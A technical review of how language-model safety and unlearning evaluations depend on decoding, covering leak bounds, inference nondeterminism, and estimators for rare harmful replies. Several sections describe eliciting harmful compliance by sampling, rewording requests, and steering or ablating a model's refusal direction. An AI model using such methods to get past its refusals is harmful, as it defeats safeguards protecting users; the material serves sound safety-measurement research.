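### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Developers use unlearning methods to remove particular information, such as private data or copyrighted text, from a trained model while keeping its other abilities. Evaluators then ask the model about the removed material and check its replies. Even a small probability of disclosure matters, since a model that reveals a password in one reply out of fifty has not unlearned it.

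Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed sampling many answers and calculating an upper limit on the probability that the next one leaks. If none of $n$ sampled answers leaks, the limit is

$$p \le 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance that the statement is false. With 1,024 clean answers and 99 percent confidence, the leak probability is below 0.45 percent. With a single clean answer, it is only below 99 percent. A greedy answer does not even support that conclusion, because it is not a random draw.

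They applied the method to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, counting an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Greedy decoding suggested that the model had forgotten the books. Under sampling, the upper limit on the leak probability was above 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions. With 1,024 answers per question and 99 percent confidence, the limit exceeds 10 percent only when about 8 percent of the answers leak, so the margin added for statistical uncertainty can't explain the result by itself. The result is still much weaker than the paper's opening claim that sampling retrieves "most if not all" of the unlearned information.

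A second experiment used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented author profiles, and measured how much each answer overlapped with the correct one. For one question, methods with identical greedy scores had very different score distributions across 1,024 sampled answers. Across the benchmark, the average sampled score matched the greedy score for two of the methods, but individual answers varied widely, so some revealed much more than the average.

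A test that measures partial leaks in this way also gives a weaker guarantee. The bound that Scholten and colleagues use adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$, which is 4.7 percentage points for 1,024 answers at 99 percent confidence. Even if no answer leaked anything, the test could not show a leak rate below 4.7 percent.

*Leak@k* (2025) notes that most tests of unlearning still use greedy decoding, but it also criticises Scholten and colleagues for averaging leaks over single answers, because a user can ask again. If one model leaks the answer to every question with a probability of 0.1, and another leaks the answers to half of the questions with a probability of 0.2 and never leaks the rest, both average 0.1. But ten attempts per question reveal 65 percent of the answers from the first model and 45 percent from the second.

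The two papers also disagree about the remedy. Scholten and colleagues add a training term that makes the model more certain of its answers to the forgotten questions, and they set the temperature to 0 whenever its average confidence is high enough. *Leak@k* argues instead that good unlearning should keep the answers varied but never produce the sensitive tokens. The temperature rule is also just a decoder setting, so anyone who has the weights can switch it off.

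### The probability behind a refusal

Safety tests have the same problem, because a refusal under greedy decoding shows only that refusing is the most likely choice at each step. Scholten and colleagues tested three open models on 100 harmful requests, using a classifier to estimate how likely each answer was to be harmful. For one request, the average estimated probability of harm across 1,024 sampled answers was well above that of the greedy answer in all three models. For the full set, they calculated the same kind of upper limit as for the Harry Potter questions and concluded that greedy decoding makes the models look safer than they are under sampling.

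Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, computed the probability from the models' own next-token distributions instead of counting samples. Their target is the total probability of all harmful continuations of a prompt $x$ within $L$ tokens:

$$H_L(x) = \sum_{y \text{ harmful}} p(y \mid x)$$

There are too many continuations to add up, so the researchers followed only the most probable tokens at each step and had another language model judge the resulting texts. None of the four open models they tested on the same 100 harmful requests gave a harmful answer under greedy decoding.

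| Model | Harmful answers, greedy | Probability of harmful continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0% | 0.211 |

The largest value is about a hundred times the smallest. The values cover only part of each distribution, because the reported settings keep at most two tokens per step and look eight tokens ahead. Leaving out harmful text outside those branches biases the values downward. The judge evaluates only the opening of a reply, which biases them upward when an opening that sounds cooperative leads to a harmless answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked the method on a different set of prompts by sampling 100 complete replies to each. Prompts with a higher computed probability tended to produce more harmful replies, with rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.73, which supports the ordering of prompts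 more than the exact values.

Refusal rates vary with the decoding settings, so a published rate means little without the settings that produced it.

### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

Repeating a test with greedy decoding often gives different answers, even though greedy decoding involves no chance. The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer kept only three significant digits and had to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

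Computing a logit takes a very large number of additions, and their order depends on how the hardware divides the work. Willison (2025) quotes a post in which the company Thinking Machines Lab attributes the resulting variation in logits mainly to server load. A service processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how many people are using the service, and it affects how the software splits its sums, so the same prompt can get different logits at busy and quiet times. This effect also occurs on processors other than graphics chips. A common explanation was that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but the post rejects this as the main cause because a typical run of a language model contains no operation that depends on which processor finishes first.

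Thinking Machines Lab published replacement routines whose results do not depend on the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode in the SGLang engine that builds on this work. Deterministic modes are slower than ordinary inference.

The differences are tiny and usually leave the most likely token unchanged. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, illustrate the exception with a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a small numerical error can reverse their order. Greedy decoding would then choose "butter", and everything after that word may differ. Under sampling, the same error would only change the frequency of "eggs" from 50.0 to 49.9 percent.

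Low precision makes such ties common. Many engines store numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format that can represent values between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. Hollows found a median top logit of 24.8 in one Qwen model. If an engine stored logits of that size in BF16, two tokens with probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47 could end up with equal logits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding in twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Accuracy and answer length varied across these combinations, and the paper recommends FP32, a 32-bit format, for reproducible results.

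### The same model in different software

An inference engine is the program that runs a model's weights and its decoder. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters in five engines and in the reference, Hugging Face's Transformers library. They used the same weights, prompts and hardware, decoded greedily and processed one request at a time. The table shows the largest difference they found, for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

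| Engine | Correct on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 78.5% |
| vLLM | 78.3% |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% |
| SGLang | 78.2% |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% |
| Ollama | 61.9% |

Most of the 16.6-point range comes from Ollama adding a second beginning-of-text marker and applying a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default, and has little to do with rounding. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7. These gains add up to more than the whole range, so the two effects overlap. A model doing arithmetic has to repeat the numbers in the question, which the penalty discourages. In a test by Song and colleagues, Llama-3-8B did best on GSM8K with a penalty of 0.9, which encourages repetition.

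Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues corrected such defaults. Techniques that speed up engines, such as reusing earlier computations when prompts share a beginning, caused these differences. Turning off this reuse in Ollama raised the DeepSeek model's score on the 198 questions of GPQA by 3.5 points, or seven questions. No single technique consistently helped or hurt. The models kept their ranking in 19 of 20 comparisons, and in the other, a lead of five questions became a deficit of one.

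Similar scores can hide many changed answers. In the worst case, Ollama and the reference disagreed on 27 percent of the GSM8K questions, although their scores differed by only 16.6 points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that even within one engine, changing only the routine that computes attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, changed the text for 39 to 55 percent of prompts.

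Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) found in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* that the backend's effect depends on the model. Over 14 measures, greedy results from Ollama differed from the reference by an average of 5.5 points for Llama-3.2-1B but 1.0 for Gemma-3-1B. With vLLM, the Llama and Gemma models matched the reference almost exactly, while Qwen2.5-1.5B differed by 2.5 points.

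### Fixed settings other than greedy decoding

A test at a temperature of 0.7 or with top-p at 0.95 rounds the model's probabilities less severely than greedy decoding does, but its result still applies only to that setting. The table shows how often a decoder would produce a bad one-token answer if the model gives that answer a probability of 0.6, 0.4 or 0.01 and the only alternative is a good answer.

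| Setting | Probability 0.6 | Probability 0.4 | Probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 64% | 36% | 0.14% |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 40% | 1% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Temperature 1.3 | 58% | 42% | 2.8% |

The sampled settings give roughly the same rates for common answers. For the rare answer, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 multiplies the rate by about twenty, and top-p removes the answer completely. A test at top-p 0.95 that never produces the answer therefore doesn't show how often a service that samples without truncation would produce it. If the answer is one token and the test was run at a known temperature without truncation, a reader can convert the rate to another temperature by hand. No formula does this for longer texts, where the outcome depends on many tokens.

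Reporting "default settings" is not enough, because each program has its own defaults. Masoudian and colleagues list the defaults that three programs apply to the same Llama-3.2-1B model.

| Software | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Repetition penalty | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 0.8 | 0.90 | 40 | 1.1 | Unlimited |
| Hugging Face | 0.6 | 0.90 | 50 | None | 20 tokens |
| vLLM | 1.0 | Off | Off | None | 16 tokens |

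The length limit is easy to overlook. A test that stops after 16 tokens misses any error in a model's second sentence, and it fails a model that explains its reasoning before answering. Masoudian and colleagues estimate that 39 percent of the variance between programs under default settings remains under greedy decoding. They attribute the rest to sampling noise and to the defaults, which a researcher can match.

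### What researchers disclose

Pape and colleagues also searched more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025 and found 9,018 in which the researchers ran open language models themselves. Of these, 2,257 released no code, and only 36 percent of those named the engine. Among the 6,098 papers that linked to a GitHub repository, 3,860 specified the software their code needed. A language model classified the papers, and the researchers checked a random sample by hand.

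The survey counted engines but not decoding settings. *Inference for Reasoning Models* claims that researchers have settled conventions for reporting these settings. That seems optimistic, because the two min-p studies with human raters applied temperature and truncation in opposite orders.

Pape and colleagues recommend that researchers who run their own models report the engine and its version, the numerical precision, the hardware, the prompt template and all decoding parameters. For models behind a commercial interface, they recommend giving the provider, the exact model name, the date and every parameter sent. They also suggest publishing the result for each question, which would let readers see how many answers changed even when the overall score stayed stable.

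### Arguments for and against greedy tests

Masoudian and colleagues recommend greedy decoding for comparing engines because it removes sampling noise, which remained noticeable even when they averaged five answers per question. This is a good reason to use it when checking whether two programs compute the same thing, but greedy decoding exaggerates the difference between their distributions. Pape and colleagues compared token probabilities up to the first point where the texts differed and found that most engines agreed with the reference to within about 1 percent, although many of the texts later diverged. Evaluators with access to the probabilities can compare them directly.

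Sampling one answer per prompt takes the same compute as greedy decoding, so the second argument for greedy decoding, that it needs only one answer per prompt, does not favor it over sampling. The average of the sampled results over the prompts is an unbiased estimate of the rate at that setting. In the opening example, with a probability of 0.4 on each of 100 prompts, the estimate would average 40 percent with a standard deviation of about 5 points, whereas greedy decoding would give 0 percent every time. A sampled test can also be repeated exactly if the researcher stores the random numbers and the engine's arithmetic is reproducible, because the decoder will then draw the same tokens.

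Joshi and colleagues argue that identical output on every run should not be the default goal, although they consider it valuable for debugging and some audits. Of their four claims about what deterministic testing hides, the claim that greedy runs underestimate rare unsafe replies agrees with measurements by Scholten and Kapoor. Their claim about reasoning is true almost by definition, because some methods draw several solutions and take a vote, which cannot change the answer if greedy decoding makes every solution identical. Their claim that models fail on reworded prompts is a reason to test more wordings, which greedy decoding also allows.

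The fourth claim is that greedy decoding hides abilities that appear abruptly as models grow. Greedy decoding can also make a gradual improvement look abrupt, because it always picks the most probable token. If the probability of a right one-token answer rose smoothly from 0.45 to 0.55 as models grew, the score on a greedy test would jump from 0 to 100 percent. The paper's broader thesis, that variability is the heart of "artificial cognition", is a philosophical position that these measurements cannot test.

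Greedy decoding is reasonable when the product decodes greedily, or when the question is what the model assigns the highest probability. Sampling at the product's own settings is better for estimating how often users will see a failure, as long as the failure is common enough to appear in the samples. If a reply has a probability of one in a million, 1,024 samples will miss it 99.9 percent of the time.

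## How the probability of rare outputs is estimated

If an event has probability $p$, the chance of missing it in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. An evaluator needs about $3/p$ samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, since $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. Measuring its probability to within about 10 percent takes far more samples, because the evaluator has to see the event roughly a hundred times.

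| Probability of the event | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it | Samples to measure it to within 10% | Average occurrences in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 100 million | 1,000 |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion | 1 |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day, while safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands. Such a test would almost certainly miss a failure with a probability of one in a million, which would then happen about a thousand times on the first day of deployment. Testing for it directly would take three million 200-token replies, or 600 million tokens.

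### Randomness in the prompts and in the sampling

The overall probability of a failure combines two sources of chance, which prompt arrives and which reply the decoder draws:

$$P = \sum_x D(x)\, r(x)$$

Here $D(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$ among all the prompts users send, and $r(x)$ is the probability of a harmful reply to it, which Kapoor and colleagues approximated from each prompt's most probable continuations. Very different models can have the same total failure rate. One might always fail on a single prompt in a million, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any prompt. Greedy decoding leaves the first model's failure rate unchanged and lowers the second's to zero. Someone who discovers the bad prompt can repeat the first model's failure, whereas in the second model every prompt is equally likely to produce the failure.

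Studies differ in which source of randomness they consider. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used greedy decoding, so the only randomness in their experiments comes from the prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, fixed the prompt and estimated $r(x)$. Jones and colleagues used $r(x)$ for a sample of prompts to forecast how large it gets among many more prompts.

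### An importance-sampling estimate by hand

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution $q$, the proposal, in which the event is common, and then corrects for the change. Each draw $y_i$ counts with a weight, the ratio of its real probability to its probability under the proposal:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\, h(y_i)$$

The function $h$ is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not.

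Suppose the first token of a reply decides whether a model complies with a harmful request, and the model complies with probability 0.00001. A researcher alters a copy of the model so that it complies with probability 0.25. Each compliant reply from the copy has a weight of $0.00001/0.25 = 0.00004$. If 6 of 20 replies comply, the estimate is $6 \times 0.00004 / 20 = 0.000012$. Its typical error is about 39 percent. Sampling directly from the original model would take about 670,000 replies to reach the same typical error.

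Suppose the model has a second way to comply, by wrapping the information in a story, with a probability of 0.00003. The true total is then 0.00004. The altered copy tells such a story with a probability of only 0.0001, which gives it a weight of 0.3. In 20 draws the researcher has a 0.2 percent chance of seeing one. Nearly every estimate will therefore be about 0.00001, a quarter of the true value, and the draws will give no sign of the error. If a story does appear, it adds $0.3/20 = 0.015$ and the estimate is hundreds of times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is exactly right, but any single estimate will be far off. If the copy could never tell the story, even the average would be too low.

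### Searching for rare inputs

Wu and Hilton applied this idea to prompts, estimating the probability that a random prompt makes one particular token the model's greedy choice. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight types of random prompt, such as hexadecimal strings or random English words, with each token drawn independently. For each model and prompt type, they ran $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) prompts to find the true probabilities, then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use about 65,000 runs of the model, too few to see most of these events even once.

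Both importance-sampling methods build a proposal that favours prompts likely to produce the target. The simpler one treats each position in the prompt separately. It uses the gradient, which shows how a small change in the input would change the output, to score how much each possible token at that position raises the target's logit, and samples high-scoring tokens more often. It refines the scores over 256 rounds, each time using prompts drawn from the latest proposal. The second method scores whole prompts by the target's logit. It can't sample from that proposal directly, so it uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, replacing one prompt token at a time and accepting or rejecting each change.

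Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ with the loss $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives 1.4, so the loss is greater for estimates that make an output seem rarer than it is. The table shows the average loss over the eight prompt types, including results for two methods that extrapolate from the network's activations and a baseline that always gives the same best-fitting number.

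| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to logits | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole prompts | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The method that treats positions separately falls behind the whole-prompt method as models grow, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. One prompt type paired letters with words ("A for American R for Return") and ended with a random letter, so the answer depended on matching two distant positions. For these prompts on the four-layer model, the whole-prompt method had a loss of 0.55, while the separate-positions method had a loss of 2.30, hardly better than guessing.

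Even the best-scoring method is imprecise. Its loss of 1.48 is what it would get if all of its estimates were about 4 times too low, or about 11 times too high. The scores also overstate how well the methods would estimate an unknown risk. Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's raw estimates, many of which were zero, with a formula fitted to other target tokens whose true probabilities they knew. Someone estimating an unknown risk would have no such probabilities to fit the formula to. The lowest true probabilities are themselves rough, since an event with a probability of one in a billion turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

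### Estimating without finding an example

Importance sampling fails when its search finds no inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a given code is computationally infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate as one in $2^{256}$ by treating the output as random.

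Activation extrapolation takes that second approach. The evaluator runs ordinary random prompts, records the network's activations, fits a distribution to them and calculates how often that distribution would produce the event. The bell-curve method in the table fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and estimates how often that gap would reach zero.

The more successful method splits the activations just before the output layer into two parts, one along a single chosen direction and one containing everything else. It assumes the parts are independent, so any first part can be combined with any second part. About 65,000 recorded activations give 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target output. Suppose the target requires an unusual first part and an unusual second part, each with a probability of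 one in 10,000. The records will contain about six or seven of each, and combining them gives an estimate of roughly one in 100 million, even though no recorded activation had both.

The method can fail because it assumes the parts are independent. If an unusual second part accompanied an unusual first part 1 percent of the time, the true probability would be one in a million, a hundred times the estimate. The method chooses parts that are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still be extreme together more often than independent ones would be. Wu and Hilton found that adding samples stopped improving the method while it was still worse than importance sampling, which suggests that the remaining error comes from the independence assumption rather than noise.

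A developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad prompts and training on them, which developers already do. Estimates from activations remain of interest because training on them could reduce failures for which nobody has found a prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive rare-event sampling to the activations of trained transformers, because text is discrete and hard to search directly. It uses the recombination method as a baseline.

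### Rare harmful replies to one prompt

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a one-token output of a tiny model is far from what worries developers. Angell and colleagues studied whole replies from five post-trained models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. They first sent each model 313 harmful requests without trying to get around its refusals. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 replies per request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0 percent. The share rose from 1.6 to 63.9 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3 to 17.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B.

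A second language model judged the replies, and its mistakes matter at this scale. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would have a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 refusals. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's replies, but an estimate far below the judge's error rate may reflect the judge's mistakes more than the model's behavior.

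Angell and colleagues then built a proposal for each model out of the model itself. The procedure, known as activation steering, has four steps:

1. Run harmful and harmless requests through the model and average the activations for each group. The difference between the averages is a direction associated with refusing.
2. Remove part of that direction from the activations while the model writes, which makes it more willing to comply.
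3. Bring this altered model closer to the original, by blending the two models' probabilities at every token or by switching to the original after the first few tokens.
4. Try many settings on a tenth of the requests and keep the one that should give the steadiest estimates.

The third step matters because a reply's weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small mismatches compound. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 200 tokens, the variance of the logarithm of the weight is 8, and a few enormous weights dominate, so 1,000 samples carry less information than one ordinary sample. If the altered model writes only the first ten tokens, the variance is 0.4, and 1,000 samples are equivalent to about 670 ordinary ones. Switching early works for refusals because the opening words largely determine whether the model complies.

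With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, each tested with 20 leading questions, and the reduction in samples was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

Angell and colleagues compared the method with direct counting only on requests that drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples, so nothing confirms the much smaller probabilities that the method also produces. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, it gives Phi-4 a probability of $5 \times 10^{-12}$. Checking that directly would take hundreds of billions of replies. The estimate may be right, but if the altered model missed the most likely way for Phi-4 to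 comply, the estimate would be too low, with no sign of the error.

Such an estimate also applies only to one exact wording of a request. The researchers had Grok-3 rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more dangerous. For the most harmful rewrite of the same request, Phi-4's estimated probability was 0.0015. Taking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect of wording, but direct sampling confirmed that the effect exists. When sampled 100 times per request, Qwen2.5-7B complied at least once with 17 percent of the original requests and 64 percent of their worst rewrites.

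The method requires access to the model's weights, both to alter the activations and to calculate the ratios, so outside testers cannot use it on closed commercial models.

### A method from physics

Physicists who simulate molecules face the same problem with events that almost never happen in an ordinary simulation. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) applied these physicists' methods to TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters trained on children's stories. They asked how often the model's continuation of a fixed opening about a rhinoceros would have an extreme readability index, a score based on word and sentence length that estimates what age of reader a text suits.

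They did not construct a separate proposal model. Instead they tilted the model's own distribution towards the property they wanted:

$$p_\lambda(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{-\lambda \phi(y)}$$

Here $\phi(y)$ is the readability index of the text and $\lambda$ sets the strength and direction of the tilt. With $\lambda = -0.5$, the tilt raises the probability of a text with an index of 12 relative to one with an index of 4 by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. To sample from a tilted distribution, the researchers repeatedly rewrote the end of a text, as Karan and Du's sampler does. They increased the tilt gradually through ten strengths in each direction. They then combined the samples from all the tilts using a standard formula from chemistry, which weights each sample to recover the original distribution.

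Dorman and colleagues generated about 400 million tokens with each method. The tilted samples covered parts of the distribution where the 4.2 million directly sampled stories included few examples or none, and made it possible to estimate densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. Doubling the length of the runs still changed some of the tail estimates by nearly their full size, so the researchers trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

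Many of the stories with the highest index were not sophisticated. In one, the rhinoceros has a friend whose name begins "Trurururu" and repeats "ru" dozens of times. A very long word raises the index, and after so many repetitions the model gives another "ru" a fairly high probability. A search for extreme scores will find texts that score high because of flaws in the measure, and an automatic judge of harmful replies could have similar flaws.

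The method also needs a score that changes gradually. With a readability index, for example, the sampler can rank a text that scores 9 as closer to a target of 12 than a text that scores 5. A label of "harmful" or "harmless" gives no such direction because nearly all texts score 0. Dorman and colleagues say such cases need a smooth substitute that tracks the real property.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

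In the forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri avoid weights altogether. They start with the original model, Qwen 3 4B, and a copy with the refusal direction removed, and they mix the two models' logits at every token:

$$z_\alpha = \alpha\, z_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{altered}}$$

The mixture is the altered copy at $\alpha = 0$ and the original model at $\alpha = 1$. To estimate how often the original complies, the method measures the mixture's compliance rate at values of $\alpha$ where compliance is common, plots the logarithm of that rate against $\alpha$, and extends a straight line to $\alpha = 1$.

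A one-token example shows why a straight line is reasonable. Suppose the logit of "Sure" is 7 below that of "Sorry" in the original model and 3 above it in the copy. In the mixture the difference is $3 - 10\alpha$, so "Sure" has a probability of 11.9 percent at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 4.7 percent at 0.6. A line through the logarithms of these two probabilities predicts 0.12 percent at $\alpha = 1$, close to the true 0.09. The logarithm of the probability is nearly linear in $\alpha$ when the probability is low, but it flattens near 100 percent, so Pernice and Aranguri fit only rates below 50 percent. A whole reply involves many tokens and many ways to comply, so the straight line is only an observed pattern there, as they acknowledge.

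Small errors grow as the line is extended. In the example, 100 samples at each of the two points would give about 12 and 5 compliant replies. If chance produced 12 and 3 instead, the line would predict 0.012 percent, about eight times too low. The real procedure reduces this risk by measuring at every step of 0.05 until compliance disappears. But adding more points would not reveal a way of complying that does not depend on the refusal direction and occurs at a low, constant rate in every mixture.

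Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on 200 harmful prompts. Among the prompts that Qwen 3 4B never complied with in 100 attempts, they tried to identify those it complied with at least once in 100,000. Their method separated the two groups as well as direct sampling did while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than importance sampling. The test measures only how well the method ranks prompts, so the result would be the same if every estimate were a thousand times too high. The version of importance sampling used for comparison was also weak, because it drew every reply from the fully altered copy of the model, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues found useful.

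### From a small test to a deployment

Estimates for individual prompts don't cover the prompts that nobody tested. If a share $F$ of prompts have a failure probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds it is $1 - F^n$. With 1 percent of prompts above the threshold, a set of 100 new prompts has a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. Angell and colleagues used this formula to predict results for 70 percent of their rewritten requests from the other 30 percent, with good results. But the calculation can't be used for thresholds higher than any value in the test.

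Jones and colleagues go further by using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. They call the probability $r$ that a prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, and convert it into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln r)$. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three known patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test.

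Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-worst has an elicitation probability $r$ of one in a million and the worst has one in 10,000. If these are the levels that one prompt in 100 and one in 1,000 reach, then $-\ln r$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, two thirds of its value, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. Two more tenfold increases at the same ratio bring it to 4.1, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should have an elicitation probability of about 1.7 percent. If the worst prompt in the test had been at 0.00003 instead, the forecast would be 0.3 percent. Jones and colleagues list this heavy dependence on a few prompts as a limitation.

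The main test used 100,000 prompts, written by a language model, for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It computed the probability that a model would reply with one fixed sentence containing the key information, which takes a single run per prompt and no sampling. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. On average they were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

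The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. In a smaller experiment that sampled actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and forecast up to 10,000 prompts, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The same fitted tail gives the probability that at least one reply goes wrong when each prompt gets a single reply, $1 - \prod_i (1 - r(x_i))$. For 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of a bad reply, this probability is 63 percent, although no single prompt is likely to get one. Jones and colleagues also observed this effect in their data.

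The forecasts cover an increase in scale of at most three orders of magnitude, while a popular service may need six. They also assume that prompts after release resemble those in the test, but people trying to break a model adapt their prompts. Pernice and Aranguri add that the straight line may describe how prompts vary within a dataset more than how a model's outputs vary.

### Choosing the decoder first

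Apart from Wu and Hilton's, these studies mostly estimated probabilities at a temperature of 1, and those estimates hold only for that setting. The decoder matters most for rare answers. If the first token of a harmful reply has a probability of one in a million, a billion queries produce a thousand such replies at a temperature of 1, about 3 at 0.7 and none with top-p at 0.95. An evaluator therefore needs to know which decoder the product will use before choosing which of these rates to estimate.

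Importance sampling is the easiest method to adapt, because the weights account for the decoder's effect. In the hand-worked example, the researcher has 20 replies from the altered copy, 6 of them compliant. Excluding the story route, a temperature of 0.7 lowers the original model's probability of complying from 0.00001 to about 0.00000007. Recalculating the weights changes the estimate from 0.000012 to about 0.00000009 without any new samples. With top-p at 0.95, every compliant reply has a weight of zero, so the estimate is also zero.

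Truncating the proposal, by contrast, causes errors that may go unnoticed. Angell and colleagues require the proposal to be able to produce every reply the original model can give, and blending in the original's probabilities guarantees this. But if the sampling software applies a default top-k of 40, the guarantee no longer holds, and harmful replies that need a token ranked 41st or lower will never appear, whatever their real probability.

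A truncated product also makes extrapolation unreliable. In the example with "Sure" and "Sorry", top-p at 0.95 would remove "Sure" once its probability fell below 5 percent, between $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. The compliance rate would then drop to zero, but a line fitted to the mixtures with higher rates would still predict some compliance in the original model.
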